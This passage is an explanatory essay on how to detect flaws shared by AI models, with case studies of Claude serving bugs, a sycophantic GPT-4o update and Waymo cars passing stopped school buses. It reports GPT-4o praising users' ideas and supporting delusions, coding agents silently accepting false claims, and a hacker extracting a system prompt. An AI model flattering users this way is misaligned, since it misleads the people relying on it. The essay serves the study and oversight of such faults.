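Consistency across data sets makes models fail separately because, if the data hardly affect the verdict, a mistake must come mainly from the random choices. A new set of choices then gives the next model a fresh chance to be right. Such consistency takes a lot of data, however, and Cohen and colleagues note that it usually requires less data to train each model on its own data set, which brings the chance of joint failure down to qᵏ.

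These results assume that each case has one fixed correct answer and that every model is accurate on most cases, so they do not directly cover haggling over a price. They also assume that the models come from separate training runs, so the theorem does not apply to copies with the same weights, which all come from one run.

Rival companies may be in a similar position if they build on the same underlying model. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues show that a shared base can raise the chance of joint failure but never lower it. Suppose one base model in ten makes every model built on it misjudge a certain listing, while the other bases never cause this error. Three models with separate bases would all fail together 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for three, or even 300, models on the same base.

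### An earlier version of the same model

Buyers can run the old and new versions of a model side by side in the same week to check whether the provider's latest update made it reveal its spending limit too early. Comparing the new version's prices with last month's would not work, because the market has changed since then. Running both versions costs little more than the purchases themselves, but the provider has to keep the old version available. This test would have suited the Claude Code users whose agent performed worse after changes to its default settings.

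Comparing two versions of a model doesn't reveal the flaws both inherited. If their flaws have a correlation of 0.9, one comparison reveals a share of only 5%, according to the formula. That share is still useful because it contains everything the update changed.

A difference between versions also doesn't show which one is better. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, put the same short questions to models from four years of releases. One test offered a choice between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat, either neutrally or with "right?" added to one of them. Among OpenAI's GPT models, the added word raised the rate of agreement by 4 percentage points in early releases and lowered it by 28 points in later ones. These results differ by 32 points, but only the neutral question shows that the later models moved further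 from their unprompted answers.

Adding "maybe?" instead raised agreement in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. Comparing versions or companies with each other would not have exposed a tendency that every model has. However, Parikh cautions that "maybe?" also weakens the claim, making it easier to accept.

Comparing versions also has practical problems. Providers change models and their settings without notice, so an old version may no longer behave as it did at release. The software around the model also affects its behavior. In Parikh's tests of coding agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with a user's false claim in three of six replies in Google's own program and in all six in another. The old and new versions should therefore run in the same software, with the same tools.

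### A skilled person

A person who haggles well can expose a flaw that every model shares. Suppose she charges $40 per bicycle and her results, like the copies', have a standard deviation of $10. After 32 purchases, for a total fee of $1,280, the users would have about an 80% chance of detecting a flaw that costs them $5 per bicycle, at the usual 5% significance level. That flaw costs the 1,000 users $5,000 every week.

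The result depends on her skill. If she also overpays by $5, the comparison won't reveal that the model overpaid. If she gets better deals than the model, better deals were possible, but hers may not have been the best possible.

Spiro's forecasts show the value of a human standard. Forecasters on Metaculus had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. The models' agreement with one another did not show that forecasts could be so much better. The comparison was uneven, though, because the human figure combines forecasts from at least 20 people who could do research, while each model gave an estimate based on a short description.

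People may also share the models' flaws, since models learn from what people write. Spiro compared the average bias of people and models on five topics, such as health and economics. For questions settled before the release of ChatGPT, the two correlated at 0.87. With only five topics, this could be chance (p = 0.053), and the resemblance disappeared in the later questions, though there were only 60 of them. If the resemblance was real, comparing models with people would miss some of the biases that models learned from people.

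A person who asks a model for advice is no longer an outside yardstick. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no clear sign that human forecasts had moved towards the models' (p = 0.36). But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a model.

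### A deal whose best price is known

The remaining option is to give the model a practice deal against a program that plays the seller. If the program accepts any offer of $155 or more and the model pays $170 on average over 100 runs, the model overpays by $15 per deal, with a standard error of about $1. That $15 measures the whole flaw, including the part g that all models share, because the standard comes from the rules of the deal, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market.

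Such tests are cheap to run. At list prices in September 2026, Parikh's short question tests cost a median of three cents per model, and the tests of coding agents about $2 per configuration. Designing the deal takes more effort, because somebody has to write the seller's behavior and work out the best achievable price, which is easy for a seller with a fixed limit and much harder for one who bluffs, gets annoyed or has another buyer waiting.

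Using another model instead of a known answer to judge the results would bring back the problem of shared mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the key marked wrong answers as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company.

A practice deal reveals only the flaws it provokes. A model that bargains well against a program may still tell a friendly human seller how much it can spend. A test with a single wording can also mislead, since replacing "right?" with "maybe?" changed agreement by about 25 points in Parikh's test. If a test is public and never changes, it may end up in a model's training data, after which a good score proves little. Parikh advises adding new scenes to the fixed ones.

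Measuring a flaw is also easier than correcting it. Fortuna and Bertalanič adjusted their models' estimates using questions with known answers, which removed the overall bias but did not reduce the errors specific to each question. Similarly, suppose a bicycle buyer finds in practice deals that her model overpays by $5 on average. It overpays by $10 for racing bicycles and pays a fair price for city bicycles, which are equally common. If she tells it to offer $5 less for everything, it will still overpay for racing bicycles, and it will start losing city bicycles that it used to buy at a fair price.

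## Faults in deployed AI systems and how they were found

A practice deal reveals a flaw only if somebody thinks to run it. People often discover faults in AI systems already in public use through complaints, video recordings or a sudden jump in some figure. Companies and regulators have described three such faults from 2025 in detail. Server bugs degraded some answers from Anthropic's Claude models, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, and Waymo's driverless cars drove past stopped school buses. In each case somebody had to work out which results to compare, as the bicycle buyers do, although none of these systems was negotiating for anyone.

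### Claude requests that reached the wrong servers

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models. Copies with the same weights gave better or worse answers depending on which machines ran them, so the faults were local.

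From August 5, Anthropic mistakenly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for a much longer context window of a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to how it spread requests across servers unintentionally increased the number sent to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

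Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a wrong server that had answered one request was likely to receive the follow-up requests too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people each send 50 messages, and that the right server answers 10% of messages badly and a wrong one 30%. If each message has its own 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, the rate of bad answers rises from 10% to 10.16%, and hardly anyone could tell. If each person instead stays on one server, 992 people see no change, while the eight on a wrong server each get about 15 bad answers instead of five, nearly five standard deviations more than normal. Both cases produce 80 additional bad answers, but sticky routing concentrates them on a few users, which makes the fault easier for those users to notice.

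At first, however, differences between users made diagnosis harder. Many people had problems while others saw normal performance, and Anthropic describes their reports as contradictory. Two more bugs with different symptoms appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes removed the most likely next token from the candidates Claude was choosing from. Whether the second bug occurred depended on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

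Users also could not tell which server had answered them. As with the flaw that affected only Spanish-speaking bicycle buyers, the differences were useful only to someone who could sort people into the right groups. Anthropic could have done this in principle, but its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Its own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

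Comparing complaints across platforms might have helped to find the cause. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs did not affect those platforms. If complaints about the same model were much more common among Anthropic's direct customers, the servers were a more likely cause than the weights, although the difference may also have arisen because customers of different platforms use the model for different things.

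Anthropic says users helped isolate the bugs by reporting specific changes, examples of odd behavior and patterns across different uses. Thai characters in an English answer are plainly wrong, so one example was enough to show that something had failed. For the bug that dropped likely tokens, engineers wrote a short piece of code that gave wrong results on Google's TPU chips and correct results on ordinary processors. Because only the hardware differed, this comparison was far more informative than one between two users with different questions. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

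### A GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat (2025), the new version praised almost any idea a user had, and there were widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. This tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT and that a single default personality could not suit them all.

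If two friends had asked ChatGPT about their business plans that weekend, it might have told them both that their plans were excellent, and comparing answers would have reassured them.

OpenAI used a better comparison before the launch. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a small A/B test in which some users received the new version while others kept the old one, which served as the outside yardstick. The company compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

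The test was flawed because it measured user ratings, which can rise even when answers become less useful. Suppose a user's rating is the sum of how useful an answer is and how pleasant it is to read. If an update lowers usefulness by two points and adds three points of pleasantness through flattery, the new version scores one point higher. Testing it on a million people instead of a thousand would only measure that one-point gain more precisely. Similarly, a shopping delegate that congratulated its user on a wonderful deal might get better ratings than one that paid $5 less and said nothing.

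The ratings may also have helped cause the flaw. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI then judged the updated model partly by the same kind of ratings, so if training had strengthened a habit because users liked it, that habit would look like an improvement in the test.

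OpenAI also tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness on prepared sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No test required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

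After the release, OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the model and what they reported. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. User feedback helped both to hide the flaw and to reveal it, probably because a thumbs-up records only that someone was pleased, whereas publishing an absurdly flattering answer lets other people judge it.

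Those people also had a written standard, OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company's models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that the behavior clearly contradicted the spec. He could reach that conclusion without comparing the model to a second one. The standard existed before the launch, but OpenAI had no test that applied it.

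Outsiders also tried comparing versions. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from the sycophantic version and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. Comparing prompts can suggest a cause in the prompt, but it cannot reveal a cause in the training, to which OpenAI attributed the fault.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

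Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a fleet of driverless taxis that all use the same driving program. All 50 American states require vehicles to halt for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and a stop arm extended from its side, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains why its cars broke this rule. Waymo had designed the software to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and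 drove on.

Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. It knew of 12 citations for this behavior, so at least 99.6% of the fleet had no known citation. Anyone who compared the cars' records would have judged up to a dozen worse than the rest, although they all ran the same software. The cited cars had merely met a bus in circumstances that triggered the defect, with a witness or camera nearby.

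NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo's cars on October 17, 2025, after a media report of a single incident in Atlanta (*ODI Resume*, 2025). On September 22, a Waymo car with nobody at the controls had stopped beside a school bus, then driven around the front of it and past the stop arm, near students who were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. The same act by a human driver would have been weak evidence about other drivers, but Waymo's cars share their software, so one car's behavior was a reason to suspect the whole fleet.

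The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review recordings from its own buses' stop-arm cameras. Bus drivers had told the district nothing about Waymo cars, its assistant police chief said, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the recordings showed violations. On November 20, the district wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week, including one in which a student was still in the road (Austin ISD, 2025).

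### What the law and the cameras added

The legal rule served as a fixed target that did not depend on how the average car behaved, which matters because human drivers break the rule too. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and four other cars then drove past. The Waymo car followed while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. The Waymo car did no worse than the average of the traffic around it, but all six cars passed the bus illegally.

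Comparing Waymo's violation rate with that of human drivers over a longer period requires knowing how often each encounters a stopped school bus. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief claims that its cars are better than people around school buses, and says that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year. That is lower than the human rate only if Waymo's cars make up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that encounter stopped buses. In a letter of December 3, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles had encountered one.

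Besides the cameras, Waymo's own monitoring also helped reveal the fault, according to the company. Waymo states that this monitoring identified an event on September 22, later judged to be the first that this behavior caused. It says its engineers found the cause in October while analyzing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with extended stop arms. The engineers were comparing the fleet with its own past, but they still needed the legal rule to know which events to count.

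The cameras gave people outside Waymo their own evidence, which became important once the company said it had dealt with the problem. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district in writing on November 5 that updates were in place. Waymo didn't finish installing them until November 17, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. The district had counted a twentieth citation by December 1. Meanwhile, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, had asked Waymo whether it had a suitable fix and would file a recall. Waymo decided on December 2 to file one.

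A camera records what a car did but not what caused it. On January 12, the car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was facing a school bus with active signals, and the worker wrongly answered "No". Correcting how the software yields to buses would not prevent that mistake. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. That count begins before the release that Waymo blames, so some of those violations may also have had another cause.

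In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. Waymo replaced the flawed release after about two months of general use, so most incidents could fall in the longer period afterwards even if they had become rarer, and people were also watching more closely by then.

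### Faults that nobody reports

All three faults left obvious traces, such as foreign characters, absurd praise or a video of a car driving past schoolchildren. A model that overpays by $5 on every bicycle leaves no such trace. The faults found so far are therefore probably not typical of those still undetected.

The number of reports also depends on who looks for faults. Austin's recordings already contained evidence of violations before anyone checked them for Waymo cars, and a district without such cameras might have had nothing to report. Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic writes that it does not usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and did not announce the April one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Waymo had less choice about answering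 NHTSA's questions, because the agency can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day from a company that fails to respond.

Later reports can reveal faults missing from earlier lists. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a flaw that could make its cars slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. Another recall notice from NHTSA covers 3,871 vehicles whose software might let them enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. If the software already had these flaws in December 2025, a list of the faults known then would have missed them.

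A count of discovered flaws cannot show how many flaws a model has. If a model has N shared flaws, each with probability π of being found, the expected number of discoveries is N · π, and the reports provide only this product. Three discoveries would be expected from four flaws that are each 75% likely to be found, but also from 300 flaws that are each 1% likely to be found.

Two independent searches can sometimes be used to estimate both the total number of violations and the share each search found. Suppose Waymo's monitoring found 30 violations in a city, cameras on the buses recorded 20, and 15 appeared on both lists. Waymo then found 15 of the 20 violations the cameras recorded, or 75%. If it found the same share of all violations, there were 30/0.75 = 40 in total, and both searches missed five. NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident, and answers to that question are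 a starting point for such a calculation.

The estimate would probably be too low, because both searches are more likely to catch the obvious cases, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance. The estimate also covers only violations of a rule that both searches were checking. If nobody tests whether a model reveals its spending limit too early, neither list will include those cases, even if many buyers overpay.
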